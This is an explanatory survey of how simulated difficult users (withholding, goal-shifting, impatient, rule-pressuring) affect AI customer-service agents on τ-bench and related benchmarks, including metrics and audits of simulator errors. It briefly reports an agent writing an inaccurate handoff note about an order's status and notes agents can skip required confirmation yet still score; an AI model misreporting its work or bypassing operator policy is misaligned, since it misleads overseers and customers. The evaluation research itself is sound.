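# How Simulated Users Who Withhold Information, Change Goals or Lose Patience Affect AI Agents

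## How an agent is tested with a simulated user

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model with written instructions, that plays the customer in a conversation so that researchers can test an AI agent without recruiting people. The agent also runs on a language model, but it can call software tools that look up and change records, for example to cancel an order or rebook a flight. If it misunderstands the customer, it may therefore take the wrong action.

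*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) compares three other ways of testing such systems, all with known weaknesses. Fixed test collections give repeatable results, but they are static and capture little of a real interaction. Studies with people capture it well, but they are expensive and nobody can repeat them exactly, because even the same person behaves differently the second time. Trials on a company's live customers are not reproducible either, and a poor system may annoy the customers. A simulated user can take on the same task hundreds of times, for any number of competing agents, but every result depends on how the program behaves in the customer's place.

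### One task from start to finish

Much of the later work on difficult users adapts τ-bench (short for Tool-Agent-User), a benchmark that the software company Sierra launched in June 2024. The benchmark has two mock businesses, an online shop and an airline (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. There are 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

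Each task begins with a user goal, an instruction that only the simulated user receives. In one shop task the user is Yusuf Rossi, zip code 19122, who wants to exchange two items from an order that has just arrived. He wants a similar keyboard with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, he will take one without a backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

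The agent must follow the shop's policy. It has to confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code. Before it changes any record, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. Success in this task depends on the rule for exchanges. The exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent must first list all the items to be exchanged and remind the customer to check that the list is complete.

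In the run that Yao and colleagues print, GPT-4o is the agent. The user first mentions "a couple of exchanges". When the agent asks for his email address, he declines to share it (his instruction contains none) and gives his name and zip code instead, which the agent uses to look him up. The agent then asks which items he wants to exchange, and he describes only the keyboard. The agent retrieves the order and the stock list, reports that the version he prefers is unavailable, and offers two alternatives. He picks the one without a backlight and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

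The user only now brings up the thermostat. The agent finds the right model, gets the user's approval again and calls the tool a second time. The tool returns an error because the order's status is no longer "delivered". The agent hands the case to a human colleague, but wrongly writes in the note that the status is still "delivered".

A script then compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. The correct database holds a single exchange request with both items, but the actual one holds a request for only the keyboard, so the run scores 0, with no partial credit. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, and a run succeeds only if both factors are 1. The factor r_action is 1 if the database matches exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the task requires, such as a refund amount the customer asked for.

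This check is easy to run and needs no human judge, but it works only if each task has a single correct ending. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote user goals until they could find no ambiguity, and ran every shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent to find suspicious tasks. They acknowledge that the check still misses some policy violations. For example, an agent that makes the right exchange without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but scores 1. Policy adherence, meaning whether the agent obeys the operator's written rules, therefore needs a separate measurement.

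### From dialogue systems to τ³-bench

Researchers simulated users long before language models could hold a conversation. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) describes an early model that chose the user's next move from the system's last move alone, so the user had no consistent aim. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints (a central bar that serves beer) and requests (the bar's name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, and at each turn the simulated user takes one or more items off the top. The system's replies can add new items. If the system offers a wine bar, for example, a correction goes on top of the stack and comes out first.

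Two features of that design anticipate later work. The number of items the program takes off at once determines how much the user volunteers, so a low number produces a user who gives information in pieces. The user's goal can also change during the conversation, for instance by losing a constraint. Schatzmann and colleagues trained a dialogue system against this simulator and then tested it with 40 people, who received a correct recommendation in 145 of 160 conversations.

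In τ-bench, a language model replaces the stack. Its prompt contains the user goal and the conversation so far, and it writes the next message freely. The wording is far more natural, but the evaluator loses direct control over when each fact comes out. For example, Rossi's instruction didn't specify that the simulator should mention the keyboard before the thermostat.

The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), gave the user tools as well. It added a telecom help desk where the user holds a mock phone and must, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. Success depends on the final state of the phone and the account. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom ones. For comparison, the researchers removed the user, gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1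 scored 18 points lower, and o4-mini 25 points lower, when they had to guide a user instead. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from working through a user, even a cooperative one.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, from 2026, adds a banking domain whose rules are spread across 698 documents, and a voice version in which the simulated caller can interrupt. It also corrects faulty tasks in the three older domains. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. Scores in the older domains have risen. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, with the default simulated user, scored 86.7% on airline tasks, 81.5% on telecom and 78.4% on retail, but 33.3% on banking. GPT-4o had scored 35.2% on the original airline tasks. The comparison is loose because Sierra had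 corrected tasks in between and Xie and colleagues scored only a held-out portion. Still, a strong agent can now usually handle an ordinary simulated user outside banking.

### How to read the scores

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of runs that end in the required state or pass the task's checker. To measure the effect of a difficult user, an evaluator also runs the same tasks with a cooperative user, who states the goal clearly and helps the agent, and calculates how far the success rate drops with the difficult one. Agents can rank differently depending on whether the drop is absolute, in percentage points, or relative to the agent's success rate with the cooperative user. If one agent falls from 80% to 60% and another from 40% to 25%, the first has the larger absolute drop (20 points against 15), but the second has the larger relative drop (37.5% against 25%). Shim, Song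 and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, report relative figures alongside the raw ones, while Xie and colleagues mainly report points.

Xie and colleagues use avg@3, the mean score over three runs of each task, averaged across tasks. They exclude runs in which the simulated user invalidated the task. For tasks scored 0 or 1, avg@3 is the success rate over three attempts. When a checker gives partial credit, such as the fraction of software tests passed, avg@3 includes it.

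An average hides how consistent an agent is, and for that Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. In plain terms, as *Bank-World* (2026) puts it for its own banking test, this is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

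If an agent succeeds in two of three runs, the estimated chance that all k runs succeed is C(2,1)/C(3,1) = 2/3 for k = 1. For k = 2 it is 1/3, because only one of the three possible pairs of runs contains both successes. For k = 3 it is 0, because the only group of three includes the failure. The older pass@k, which programming benchmarks use, estimates the chance of at least one success in k runs and gives 2/3, 1 and 1 for the same results.

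Agents with the same average can differ widely in consistency. An agent that always solves half its tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 50%, while one that solves every task half the time has a pass^8 of about 0.4%. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which involves no simulated user, shows a similar difference between Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They score 0.29 and 0.28 on a single run, but over eight runs Kimi K3 falls to 0.00 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only to 0.18. The strongest model there, Claude Opus 5.5, falls from 0.69 to 0.44.

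Papers do not all define pass^k the same way. Xie and colleagues use it for the share of tasks in which at least k of three runs succeeded. A task with two successes in three runs then scores 1, 1 and 0 for k = 1, 2 and 3, instead of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 under the original definition. Their table therefore lists a pass^1 of 94.4% and an avg@3 of 81.5% for GPT-5.4 on telecom, while the original definition would make the two equal. Their pass^2 of 79.6% would become about 73.5%, assuming three valid runs for every task. Only pass^3 is the same under both definitions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives the unbiased formula and also a variant that raises the observed success rate to the power k. For two successes in three runs, this variant gives 8/27, or about 30%, at k = 3, and its estimates are too high on average when there are few runs.

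Yao and colleagues set the agent's sampling randomness to zero and the simulated user's to a normal level, so the runs differ mostly in how the same customer phrases the same request. A good pass^k in this set-up is evidence that the agent tolerates rewording, but not that it can handle a customer with a different temperament.

### The behaviours that make a user difficult

Researchers usually create such a customer by adding a persona, a written description of the simulated user's behaviour that is separate from its goal. The table lists the main kinds of difficult behaviour. The first two utterances come from Yao and colleagues' conversations, the next four come from Shim and colleagues, and the last is invented.

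| Behaviour | What the user does | Example utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Knows a fact the agent needs, but gives it late, in part or only when asked | "Starting with the mechanical keyboard from this order…" (the thermostat comes up later) |
| Goal shift | Adds, revises, withdraws or replaces a request midway | "In that case just cancel it" (after asking to change a flight) |
| Impatience | Gets angry at delays or failures | "Stop wasting my time and just get it done!" |
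| Digression | Brings up matters unrelated to the task | "By the way, where do you think I should visit first…?" |
| Incoherence | Sends fragments or garbled messages | "I want to res" |
| Impossible request | Asks for something the agent's tools cannot do | "Book me a window seat on the train" (the tool has no seat option) |
| Pressure against rules | Pushes the agent to break the operator's policy | "Your colleague waived the fee last time, so you can too." |

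The categories overlap. An impatient customer may push for an exception, and a user who changes goals without fully saying so (a silent goal shift) is also withholding information.

### Why a cooperative user may flatter an agent

Rossi's case shows how much a test result can depend on the way the simulated user gives information. The agent failed because it did not ask for the full list of items before using a tool that works only once. If the user had named the keyboard and the thermostat together, the same agent might well have put both into one call and passed, without the test revealing this weakness.

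Shim and colleagues call most existing simulators "agent-friendly" for this reason. Xie and colleagues argue that language models without special instructions tend to play helpful, cooperative customers, and that standard tests therefore probably overestimate agents. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that changing only the simulated user changed the benchmark results of the same GPT-5.5 agent.

The default user isn't always the easy one. In another shop task from Yao and colleagues, the user approves the lamp an agent recommends without checking the lamp's features, and it is the wrong one. A fussier customer might have caught the mistake. Barres and colleagues found that agents tended to do better with a relaxed, moderately competent persona than with an anxious one who shares information only when asked. But with no persona, they did about as badly as with the anxious user, or worse.

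A lower score with a difficult user can also have more than one explanation. The simulator may have made the task unsolvable by mistake, or it may behave unlike any real customer, which is why *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulator with people on τ-bench. The concern about cooperative users is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires a controlled comparison that keeps the agent, tasks and simulator backbone (the language model that plays the user) the same and changes only the user's behaviour.

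## Building a simulated user who behaves in a chosen way

To test how a behaviour affects an agent, an evaluator needs to turn that behaviour on in the simulated user, set its strength and keep it there, without changing the user's goal. Researchers mainly do this by describing the behaviour in the simulator's prompt, adding separate programs that produce it, or altering the calculations inside the model that plays the user. Each method generally gives more control than the one before it, but requires more work or more access to the model.

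### Describing the behaviour in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence about the customer's manner to the user goal. τ-bench's tasks contain such sentences, for example "You are extremely distraught". *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) puts the emotion in a separate field of the simulator's prompt, beside the task instruction, so an evaluator can change the emotion without changing the facts. The method works with any model, including those available only through a paid API, and a new behaviour takes minutes to write.

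Models react very differently to the same description of a user. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models as simulated users on τ-bench. Given the "distraught" instruction, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, whereas GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." Zhu and colleagues call the exaggerated reaction directive amplification. To measure it, they used GPT-4o to remove the behavioural phrases from every task, leaving only the facts and requests, and compared the simulators' language with and without those phrases.

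| Simulator backbone | What they measured | With behavioural phrases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Acted-out gestures, such as sobbing | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Acted-out gestures | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Words of frustration | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Average message length | 1,218 characters | 514 characters |
| GPT-4o | Words of frustration | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Removing the phrases raised a GPT-4.1 agent's average success across the six simulators from 61.4% to 68.4% on the shop tasks, but barely changed it on the airline tasks (48.7% to 48.3%). Exaggerated language does not seem to explain the rise. It was largest, at 16.7 points, with GPT-4o as the user, whose wording barely changed, and only 1.8 points with GPT-5-mini, whose messages shrank by more than half. Part of this difference may be chance, since with GPT-4o as the user and no behavioural phrases,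 the agent's airline score was 42% in one run and 50% in another. But a phrase such as "be insistent" can also change what a customer will accept without making him sound more upset.

The model that plays the user affects the agent's success rate even when the phrases describing the user's behaviour are removed. Without them, the same agent solved 50.9% of the shop tasks when GPT-5-mini played the user, and 77.2% when GPT-4o or GPT-5 did. The comparison therefore has to use the same model to play the user.

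### Taking the description from real people

Models can also soften a difficult user by writing in the tidy, polite prose they use as assistants. Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid both exaggeration and softening by using profiles of real people instead of invented descriptions. They started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and kept 21,637 English conversations of at least three turns, from 7,311 users. GPT-4o then used each user's messages to write up to 15 instructions for imitating that person, with quotations as examples. This produced 7,275 profiles.

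One instruction, for example, is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, and it is paired with quotations such as "hmm i think the older people". The quotations show the model how far to take the habit, since instructions alone can lead it to caricature the user. In the simulator's prompt, the task determines what the user says and the profile determines how they say it. The prompt has to state this firmly, because weaker models otherwise acknowledged the profile but still wrote polished sentences.

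To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues took 600 real conversations, had GPT-4o extract the user's task from the opening messages, and had a simulated user pursue the same task with a GPT-4o agent. A GPT-4o judge then decided whether the real and simulated users matched on five aspects of behaviour. The match rate rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one.

That average includes technical knowledge, which matched in about 93% of cases with or without a profile. Across the other four aspects, the profile raised the match rate from 6.9% to 33.3%, so the judge still found a mismatch in about two thirds of cases. Demeanour and patience improved most (7.2% to 39.0%) and language style least (6.2% to 26.2%).

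The test may also make the profiles look somewhat better than they are. Zhu and colleagues deleted any quotation that came from the test conversation, but they kept the instructions. In 150 of the 600 cases the user had only one conversation, so GPT-4o had written the instructions from the same conversation that the simulator then had to match.

On τ-bench, adding randomly chosen profiles lowered the GPT-4.1 agent's average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. These drops are smaller than the variation across three draws of profiles, where results with the same backbone typically varied by 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on shop tasks. A profile can also interfere with the task, as when a terse user left out a restriction and the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two.

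Profiles suit an evaluator who wants a varied, lifelike set of users. They are less suitable for isolating one behaviour, because each profile includes all of a person's habits. WildChat's users also skew young, and they were talking to a general chatbot, not seeking a refund from an airline.

### Adding a module for each behaviour

When a simulated customer is controlled only by a prompt, the model's output determines when a behaviour appears and whether the customer still mentions everything the agent needs. Shim and colleagues built NCUser, a simulator that controls these things with separate modules. Its core is τ-bench's ordinary prompted customer, played by GPT-4.1-mini. Further language model calls control which facts the customer gives the agent, when the conversation ends and how the customer misbehaves.

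NCUser first splits the user goal into pieces of information. One airline task has five: the customer's ID, the route from Atlanta to Philadelphia, the wish for the cheapest economy flight, the new date and the refund to the original payment method. After each user message, a tracker marks which pieces it conveyed. If the simulated customer tries to end the conversation before conveying every piece, another model call adds the missing ones to the message and the conversation continues.

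An ending verifier removes the end marker when a customer has said everything but leaves the conversation too soon. In one example, the agent lists the details of a flight booking and asks for confirmation. The customer answers "Yes, please go ahead" and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to make the booking.

Shim and colleagues add one module per behaviour to this cooperative customer. For impossible requests, GPT-4.1-mini reads the agent's tool list and writes three extra requests that none of the tools can fulfil, such as checking that a guesthouse accepts pets, and that don't contradict the customer's original goal. For digression, a module picks a random persona from a large collection, writes a remark or question in that persona's character and merges it into the customer's next message. If the agent ignores it, the customer complains.

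The module for incomplete messages either rewrites a normal message in the style of five real fragments from chatbot logs or cuts the message off at a random point. The tracker then marks the lost information as unsent, so the customer has to supply it later.

The customer's impatience can be triggered by a message in which the agent reports that it cannot do something, or by a delay. NCUser infers a delay when the customer has given every piece of information and the agent still hasn't finished. Each trigger raises the probability of an outburst. For each outburst, the module chooses at random between insults, threats (such as legal action or bad publicity) and demands to hurry up, and writes the message at one of three levels of anger. From then on, another call rewrites the customer's messages in a dry, sarcastic tone without changing the facts.

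This simulated customer gets angry in response to the agent, which is more plausible than being furious from the first line. But it also means that different agents face different customer behavior, since a slow agent provokes more anger and one that solves the task at once may provoke none. The agent also cannot calm the customer down, because the sarcasm lasts until the end of the conversation.

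Shim and colleagues compared NCUser with a prompt-only version, which described the same behaviours in words and had no modules. GPT-4.1-mini was the agent, and each difficult customer showed two behaviours at once. On MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings, the agent succeeded in about 93% of runs with a cooperative customer from either version. When the customer was impatient and sent incomplete messages, the agent succeeded in 92.4% of runs with the prompt-only version and 80.1% with NCUser. The success rates were 90.4% and 78.1% when the customer sent incomplete messages and made impossible requests, and 87.6% and 76.1% when the customer sent incomplete messages and digressed.

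The largest gaps thus all involve incomplete messages, which a module produces by changing the text directly. The gap was 7.3 points for impatience with digression and only 2.3 points for impatience with impossible requests. On τ-bench, prompting again had little effect in most combinations, while NCUser lowered the agent's success rate from 45.5% to between 33.8% and 40.9%.

Missing information does not seem to explain the lower scores. Shim and colleagues measured initial goal alignment, the share of conversations in which the customer conveyed the whole goal at the first attempt. On MultiWOZ this share was between about 89% and 99% for both versions, and the success rates count only conversations that passed this check.

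Human annotators also compared conversations from the two versions, based on 30 tasks, and chose NCUser's as more realistic about 70% of the time. They chose it 83% of the time for impatience and 67% for digression. They compared only the two simulators, so this doesn't show that either resembles a real customer.

To provide this extra control, NCUser makes several model calls for each customer message and needs a separate module for each new behaviour. It can also need changes for a new setting. For a programming benchmark in which the agent mostly asks questions, Shim and colleagues removed the failure trigger and kept only the delay trigger.

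### Steering the model's internal activations

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes TraitBasis, a method that changes a simulated customer's behavior by adjusting the language model's hidden state, leaving the prompt and the finished message alone. The hidden state is a long list of numbers representing each token (a word or part of one), which successive layers update before the model picks the next token. The method relies on the assumption that a trait such as impatience corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers. Moving the hidden state in that direction should make the customer's next words more impatient.

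To find the direction, the evaluator writes pairs of customer replies to the same message, one with the trait and one without. When the agent asks the customer to deactivate an old device, for example, the sceptical reply doubts that this will solve the problem and the neutral reply agrees to do it. The model that plays the user, Llama 3.1 8B, processes both conversations. The evaluator records the hidden states at one layer and averages them over all tokens, which gives one vector for each conversation. The trait vector is the average difference:

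v = (1/n) × Σ (p_i⁺ − p_i⁻),

where p_i⁺ and p_i⁻ are the averaged hidden states of the i-th pair with and without the trait, and n is the number of pairs.

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, and the differences for two pairs were (2, −1) and (2, 1). Their average is (2, 0). Averaging keeps the change in the first number, which goes with the trait in both pairs, and cancels the changes in the second, which come from accidental differences in wording. He and colleagues found that one pair was not enough and more than four gave no further gain, so they used four. To choose the layer, they generated ten-turn conversations with each layer's vector and asked five annotators which showed the trait most clearly.

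While the model writes the customer's messages, the evaluator adds the vector to its hidden state h. Several traits combine by simple addition:

h ← h + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

The number c₁ sets the strength of the first trait, c₂ sets the strength of the second, and so on. The evaluator can therefore make a customer more impatient, or make an impatient customer sceptical too, by changing a number, without training the model further.

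The quality of a vector depends on the pairs used to build it. He and colleagues print four pairs for confusion, and three of them contrast a calm customer with an angry or suspicious one. One of these "confused" customers writes, "This is ridiculous. Hello?? Are you being serious??" A "confusion" vector built from such pairs may add a good deal of anger.

He et al. compared TraitBasis with a prompted user and with two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For one version they retrained the whole model on about 13,000 examples, and for the other they trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each trait. Each method produced 240 conversations covering impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence at three strengths. The table gives the human annotators' judgements.

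| Measure | Prompt | Full training | LoRA adapter | TraitBasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (Elo rating) | 1530 | 1561 | 1285 | 1624 |
| Fidelity: annotators identify the stronger version | 75.0% | 95.0% | 68.8% | 97.5% |
| Stability: trait fades | 94.3% | 65.7% | 86.0% | 22.9% |
| Stability: trait stays the same | 1.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 24.8% |
| Stability: trait grows | 4.4% | 29.4% | 9.6% | 52.4% |
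| Compositionality: annotators name both traits | 37.9% | 51.9% | not tested | 62.5% |

Elo ratings turn pairwise choices into a ranking. TraitBasis's lead of 63 points over full training means that annotators would prefer its conversation about 59% of the time. The fidelity test compared only the low setting, which is a neutral user, with the high one, so it shows that people notice when the trait is on, but not that the medium setting lies in between.

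To check whether a trait stayed stable, annotators compared the first four user turns with the last four. TraitBasis was the only method whose traits usually lasted, but in about half of its conversations the trait grew stronger. He and colleagues consider this realistic, since people do get angrier. Still, an evaluator who sets a trait to a medium level can't count on it being at that level by the end.

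Prompts have the most trouble combining traits. When simulated users were meant to be both impatient and incoherent, annotators noticed the incoherence in 2.5% of the prompted conversations and 42.5% of the steered ones, while the impatience was obvious in nearly all of both. Random guessing would identify the right pair of traits about 17% of the time.

GPT-4.1 wrote the prompted customers' messages and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the steered ones, so some of the difference between prompting and steering may come from the model rather than the method. When He and colleagues repeated three of the tests with another model, Qwen3-8B, steering still beat full training. However, the trait now faded in 62.6% of conversations, so most of the method's stability was specific to Llama. They then used the steered customers in τ-Trait, an extended version of τ-bench, where most agents scored lower than with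 the default user.

### Choosing a method and checking the behaviour

The choice depends first on access to the model that plays the user. The agent can be any model in all four cases.

| Method | Access to the user's model | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | Ordinary chat interface | A quick first test | Strength depends on the backbone and fades |
| Profile of a real user | Ordinary chat interface, plus chat logs to build profiles | A varied set of communication styles | Hard to isolate one behaviour |
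| Modules | Ordinary chat interface, several calls per message | Behaviour that reacts to the agent | Each behaviour needs its own module |
| Steering | The model's hidden states, so an open model that the evaluator runs | Graded or combined traits | Depends on good pairs; impossible through a chat interface |

An evaluator can also use a ready-made simulator. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained small models at Meta to show 13 behaviours found in real conversations. They report that the larger one beat a prompted Claude Opus 5 by 13.4 points on the RealUserSim benchmark. An evaluator who doesn't yet know which behaviour to test can use a program to search for personas that make the agent fail, as Xie and colleagues do.

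Before attributing a lower score to impatience, the evaluator needs evidence that the simulated customer was impatient. The fidelity test by He and colleagues is a good way to check this. Annotators see two unlabelled conversations on the same task, with the trait set to different strengths, and say which shows it more strongly or that they can't tell. Adding pairs at medium and high strength would show whether those settings produce noticeably different behaviour. Comparing early and late turns shows whether the behaviour lasted.

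Counting angry words and stage directions and measuring message length takes little effort and quickly reveals a simulated customer who overacts. These measures can supplement reading the conversations but can't replace it, because GPT-4o's wording hardly changed in Zhu and colleagues' experiment while the agent's score changed a lot. With a modular simulator, the evaluator should also log how often each module acted. NCUser's anger, for example, depends on triggers and chance, so some runs with an "impatient" customer may contain no anger.

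Language models are risky judges of which traits a simulated user shows. In the compositionality test, He and colleagues also asked Claude to name the two traits. It named them correctly in 70.4% of the prompted conversations but only 21.7% of the steered ones, almost the reverse of the human result. They suspect that Claude favored the prompted customers because they used obvious keywords. An evaluator who wants to automate the check should first compare the model's judgments with people's on a sample of conversations.

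A simulated customer who passes these checks can still spoil a test. For example, the customer may be convincingly impatient but hang up before mentioning the second item. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examines whether existing measures penalise a simulator that changes the user's goal, drops constraints or ends the conversation early. It concludes that a high score does not necessarily mean the simulator gives useful feedback on an agent.

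## Checking that a difficult user has not made the task impossible

A run can fail because the simulated user ends the conversation too early or because the agent makes a mistake, and the score doesn't show which happened. Before attributing a lower score to the agent, an evaluator therefore has to establish task integrity, meaning that the simulated user's behaviour left the task valid and solvable.

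### Errors that break the task

In τ²-Bench, Barres and colleagues divide the simulated user's mistakes into task-critical errors, which make the task impossible for any agent to complete, and task-benign errors, which break the simulated user's instructions but leave the task solvable.

To count these errors, two annotators reviewed each conversation between a GPT-4.1 agent and a GPT-4.1 simulated user. The annotators had the user's private instructions and the full record of messages and tool calls. They checked whether each user turn followed the general guidelines and the specific instructions, used the tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally.

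| Domain | Conversations | Task-critical errors | Task-benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
| Shop | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% |

In one airline conversation, the simulated user was instructed to ask for a human agent if his outbound flight was unavailable. The AI agent told him the flight was unavailable and offered to search for others. He accepted the offer and ended the conversation without asking for a human agent. Most critical errors in these domains came from users dropping a requirement in this way or, in the shop conversations, leaving too early. When users invented details or broke turn-taking rules, the errors were usually benign because the agent could recover.

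Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the user's tools. A simulated customer who reads the signal strength off a mock phone has less to remember and less opportunity to make things up. In all eight telecom errors, the user marked the transfer to a human as done before the agent had made it.

The rate was lower still in the banking domain of τ³-Bench, where only 4 of 194 conversations (2.1%) contained a task-critical user error. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, sampled two conversations for each of the domain's 97 tasks and had two annotators with customer-service expertise label every user message. GPT-5.2 played the user, with explicit rules for what to do at key points. For example, after the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Shi and colleagues did not test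 whether the model, the rules or the tasks explain the lower rate.

These rates are for users who were not given a deliberately difficult persona, except in the few tasks that include one. Even so, if 12% of runs contain an error that no agent could overcome, a perfect agent can score at most 88%.

### The audit of τ-Trait

Difficult users may break the task more often. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, the benchmark in which He and colleagues used steered customers, with 218 conversations for each trait. They found task-critical errors in 244 (28.0%). The rate was 31.2% for sceptical users, 29.8% for incoherent ones, 25.7% for impatient ones and 25.2% for confused ones. Some conversations had more than one error label. The most common error was a missing constraint (156 labels), followed by breaches of conversation structure (94) and ungrounded claims (27). No user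 ended a conversation too early.

The auditors have an interest in a high figure because they cite it as a reason to use TIPER, their own method for finding difficult personas, which screens out personas that break tasks. In the appendix on the audit, they do not say whether people or language models assigned the labels. They also give no figure for τ-Trait's users with the trait switched off, so we cannot tell from the audit how many errors the traits caused. He et al. steered much smaller models than the GPT-4.1 that played the user in τ²-Bench, and a small model may lose track of its instructions with or without an added trait.

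Xie and colleagues also counted every breach of conversation structure as critical, although Barres and colleagues found such breaches typically benign. If these breaches were excluded, the rate would be about 18% to 21%, depending on how the labels overlap. That is still higher than the 12% to 13% in τ²-Bench's shop and airline domains, but the gap is much smaller than with the headline figure.

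### Errors that the score does not reveal

A simulated user can also make a task too easy by volunteering information. The standard instructions in τ²-Bench tell the user to give information only when the agent asks for it. In one telecom conversation from *UserProxyBench*, the user instead opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

The benchmark measures how faithfully a model plays the user separately from the agent's performance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each of 375 tasks, based on the user's private instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user. A conversation passes only if the user meets every criterion that applies.

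GPT-5.5 was the agent in every run, and seven different models played the user. The agent's average score ranged from .644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the user to .796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the shop tasks alone, it ranged from .588 to .886. With one run per task, chance accounts for some of this variation, but the 30-point gap on the 114 shop tasks is too large to be mostly chance.

The most common fault was revealing facts too early, with 480 cases. For a given simulator and domain, the agent's pass rate was on average only about 4 points lower in conversations with this fault than in those without it, and in many of these comparisons it was higher. Departing from the goal, which includes giving up or accepting an outcome that the instructions forbid, was rarer (134 cases), but the pass rate was about 52 points lower in conversations where it happened. These are associations, since nobody inserted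 the faults on purpose. The 52 points probably overstate the fault's effect, because a user may give up after the agent has already gone wrong.

The task reward cannot detect a user who reveals too much, because it depends mainly on the final state of the database or the phone. An agent that receives the phone number unprompted looks up the same account and reaches the same final state as one that had to ask for it, so both score 1. In successful runs with users who revealed too much, the agent averaged 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored .947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the user, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the role faithfully in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%.

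In tests with difficult users, simulator errors can distort the result in either direction. The agent looks fragile when a simulated customer contradicts his own goal, and robust when the customer reveals an account number he was supposed to withhold. In the second case, the evaluator sees no drop in performance that would prompt a closer look.

### A checking procedure

Before running any agent, researchers first show that each task has a solution. In *BizAgentBench*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) replay a reference solution for each of their 50 payment-company tasks. For Shi and colleagues' banking tasks, reviewers who had not written them worked through at least one valid solution to each. These checks rule out faulty tasks, but a simulated user can still spoil a particular run.

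For each run, the evaluator lists the facts and requirements in the user goal, then finds the message in which the user conveyed each one or confirms that the agent could have obtained it by asking or looking it up. In the Yusuf Rossi case, the agent could have learned about the thermostat by asking for the full list of items, so the run is valid and the agent is responsible for the failure. If the agent had asked and Rossi had answered that the keyboard was the only item, the run would be invalid.

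The hard cases depend on how the user would have answered a question that the agent never asked. The human annotators who worked with Xie and colleagues marked a run as uncertain when they could not tell this from the record. An evaluator can often resolve such a case by restarting the conversation where the agent could have asked the question and asking the simulated user several times.

When the user has tools, tool logs are more reliable than a language model's judgement. *UserProxyBench* found 54 of 658 telecom conversations in which the user had skipped a required action on the phone. The language model judge had passed 23 of these on every criterion that applied.

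The evaluator should audit successful runs as well as failed ones, including runs with the cooperative user. Removing invalid runs from the failures alone can only raise the score, and leaks turn up mostly in runs that succeed. For the τ³-Bench domains, Xie and colleagues had two language models judge every test run without telling them whether the agent had succeeded, and excluded a run if either model objected. They instructed the judges to treat a false alarm as worse than a miss. For example, a run passes if the user forgets part of his goal, but not if he actively contradicts it. A stricter rule would exclude more runs, so the published results should include the rule along with the number of runs excluded.

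Running the same persona with several models as the simulated user shows whether a result depends on how one model plays the role. Xie and colleagues tested a telecom persona that lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 also played the user. The drop was 4.3 points when DeepSeek V4 Flash played the user and 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 5 did, each compared with the same model playing the default user. A somewhat smaller effect was to be expected with the other models, because the researchers had searched for the persona with GPT-5.4 as the user. The other models may also have played the persona more mildly, without any of the three making the task impossible. A large difference between models is therefore a reason to read the conversations, but it doesn't prove there was an error.

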